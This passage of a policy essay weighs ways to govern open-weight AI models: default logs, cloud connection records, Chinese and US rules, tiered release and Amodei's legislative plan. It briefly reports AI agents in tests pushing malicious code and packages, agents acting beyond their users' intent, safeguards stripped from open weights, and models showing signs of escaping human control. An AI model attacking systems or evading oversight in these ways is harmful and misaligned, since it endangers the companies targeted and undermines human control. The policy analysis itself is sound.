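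Safeguards that are on by default in agent software, such as logs and allowlists, could prevent many accidents even if they did nothing about crime. A user who wants to attack someone can avoid them by editing open-source software or writing a replacement. But nobody running the summer's tests wanted the models to break into real companies, and a user in that position has no reason to remove the safeguards. The software's maker doesn't have to receive the logs, as long as the software keeps them on the user's machine long enough for someone to investigate an incident.

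Website operators are the only enforcers on the list whose controls work regardless of who made the model and where it runs. They can require a login, limit requests or refuse a suspicious upload. During AISI's test, the open-source maintainer manually rejected Mythos 5's malicious code. But an operator sees only what an agent does on its own site, and usually can't tell which model is behind a request or what the user asked for. Operators also differ widely in how closely they watch their sites. The malicious package in Irregular's test stayed on PyPI for about an hour, whereas OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki for two months.

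Making websites the main line of defence would be unfair because they would bear the burden of other people's agents. It would be better to require cloud firms to keep connection records for customers who run the most capable models, and to require makers of agent software to turn on a local log by default. Keeping connection records would reduce those customers' privacy, but less so if the records contained only addresses and times and investigators needed a specific reason to open them. With those limits, a company such as Hugging Face could still analyse an attack on rented machines without showing anyone the evidence.

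The two duties would catch careless users and many ordinary criminals, but not a capable criminal with private hardware. They would also leave evidence when an agent did something its user never intended.

### Chinese models and Chinese rules

Hugging Face and the largest American cloud firms fall under US law, but most of the companies that develop the strongest open-weight models, including Moonshot, fall under Chinese law. China's government, unlike the US government, could therefore order tests or safeguards before these companies publish their weights.

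The Chinese government has sent mixed signals about whether it wants to restrict open-weight models. In July, President Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source, and some observers took this as a promise that Chinese companies would keep releasing weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the same speech also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Chinese policy has long insisted on both development and security, even when they conflict, and in Webster's view the government had not yet decided how to balance them for open models.

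China moved further towards controlling AI in November. Its economic planning agency announced on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), published the same month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints.

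A standard for the whole life cycle could extend safeguards beyond testing for a hosted model, since a Chinese regulator can inspect the provider's monitoring at any time. But an open-weight model's life cycle continues on machines all over the world, and Chinese and American regulators cannot readily inspect servers in each other's countries. The standard could still do a lot at release, such as requiring a developer to test the model with its refusals removed, or to offer it only as a hosted service until outside evaluators had finished.

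How much a standard helps people in other countries depends largely on which risks it addresses. China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues describe them as mainly addressing content control, intellectual property and users' rights. New rules with the same priorities would do little to help a foreign company if an AI agent attacked its systems.

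The United States could also restrict Chinese models from entering the country. Harvard Law Review mentions an earlier executive order, on threats to American information technology from foreign adversaries, that targets imports, unlike export controls. The order was a poor basis for action against Anthropic, but it seems to fit a Chinese model better. But the emergency powers behind it don't cover "informational materials", and a court might decide that published weights count as such.

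The idea has support in the administration. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described sanctions as "on the table", but that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. A ban would push American cloud firms to stop offering Kimi and GLM, but people who already had the weights could keep using them privately. The businesses most likely to obey would be those that cloud firms could most easily monitor. A ban could also have deprived Hugging Face's responders of the model they used when American ones refused.

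Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* instead proposes requiring every model, wherever its developer is based, to pass safety tests before entering the US market. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and would continue after release. This has the advantage of treating a dangerous American model like a dangerous Chinese one. The requirement would work mainly through companies that sell or host the model, so it would not cover private downloads. But Moonshot would have a commercial reason to make its models safer, because it would lose American business customers if they failed the tests.

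Ansari notes that countries acting together can set up shared certification bodies and recognise each other's checks, which no country can do alone. Under an agreement between the two governments, a developer could put a model through one set of tests before publishing its weights in either country. The agreement would not restrain the governments' own use of AI, because either could run a model on its own hardware, where Ansari finds no control adequate.

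### Tiered release

If nobody can reliably enforce a safeguard after publication, the decision to publish becomes the most important control. Özcan and colleagues propose replacing the choice between open and closed release with a series of tiers. How openly a developer may release a model would depend on a rigorous risk assessment, and the developer would publish the weights only with credible evidence that the risks can be controlled. For example, a developer might start with a hosted service, then give the weights to vetted researchers and defenders, and later publish them.

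*Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another releases a similar one after minimal evaluation. The report therefore proposes that developers build and distribute models, evaluators and standard-setters define the thresholds, and governments enforce them. Without a common threshold, tiers would only formalise what careful developers already do, and the public could still download whatever less careful developers released.

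The evidence required for the most open tier may be very hard to provide. Testers have stripped safeguards from open-weight models in minutes, so a developer can't rely on safeguards to show that a dangerous ability is under control. The developer would have to show that the model lacks the ability, or that defenders have already prepared for it. In practice, the tiers would depend mostly on capability, and some models might never reach the most open one.

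If a single vetted recipient in the middle tier leaks the weights, the model moves to the most open tier for everybody. A leak becomes more likely as more organisations receive copies. If each of 50 recipients had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%, compared with about 5% for five recipients. A government that wanted defenders to have their own copies would need to keep the group small or require strong security from each member.

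### Amodei's plan and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to intervene even earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would require frontier labs to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A lab would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

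Amodei had argued in June that the government should be able to block a model's deployment if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was presumably not what Amodei had in mind.

Two parts of the plan would fill gaps that other measures leave. Evaluators inside a lab could see internal use directly, reducing the dependence on company summaries that Kwon and Casper describe. A power to block training would apply before any weights existed, so it would work equally well on developers that intended to publish them. But a US law would not stop training in China, and the plan would not control what users do with weights they have downloaded. It would give strong control over what American labs create,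 but addressing use would also require something like the duties on cloud firms and agent software.

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. There are grounds for suspicion, since Anthropic sells hosted models and, as Webster notes, faces cheaper competition from Chinese models that customers can run and alter themselves. Mandatory assessments also take a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Anthropic's. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, perhaps because the danger is obvious to competitors or because a slowdown would suit all the established companies.

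But a company's motive for supporting a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good, and parts of this plan would hurt Anthropic, such as the waiting period, which would most affect the labs with the strongest models. The charge would be stronger if the law covered developers far behind the frontier, or if the large labs could write the tests that their competitors had to pass. Congress could avoid both problems by setting a high threshold for coverage and having a public body write the tests.

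Defenders of open models object to restrictions on broader grounds. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers preserve a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely, abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and look more to the firms that provide access to models. The Hugging Face case supports the point about defensive tools. Looking more to access providers is also compatible with a duty on cloud firms, since they often provide that access.

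Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a middle position that seems right. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says they should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk, because their ordinary use creates foreseeable dangers, as it does with closed models. The industry's letter is a good argument against banning Kimi, but a much weaker one against testing it before an American cloud firm offers it to thousands of businesses.

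American law may limit how far any of these proposals can go. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should have free-speech protections either way. Requiring a licence to publish would be the most open to constitutional challenge, while requiring cloud firms to keep connection records would be less so, because it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing or downloading a model.
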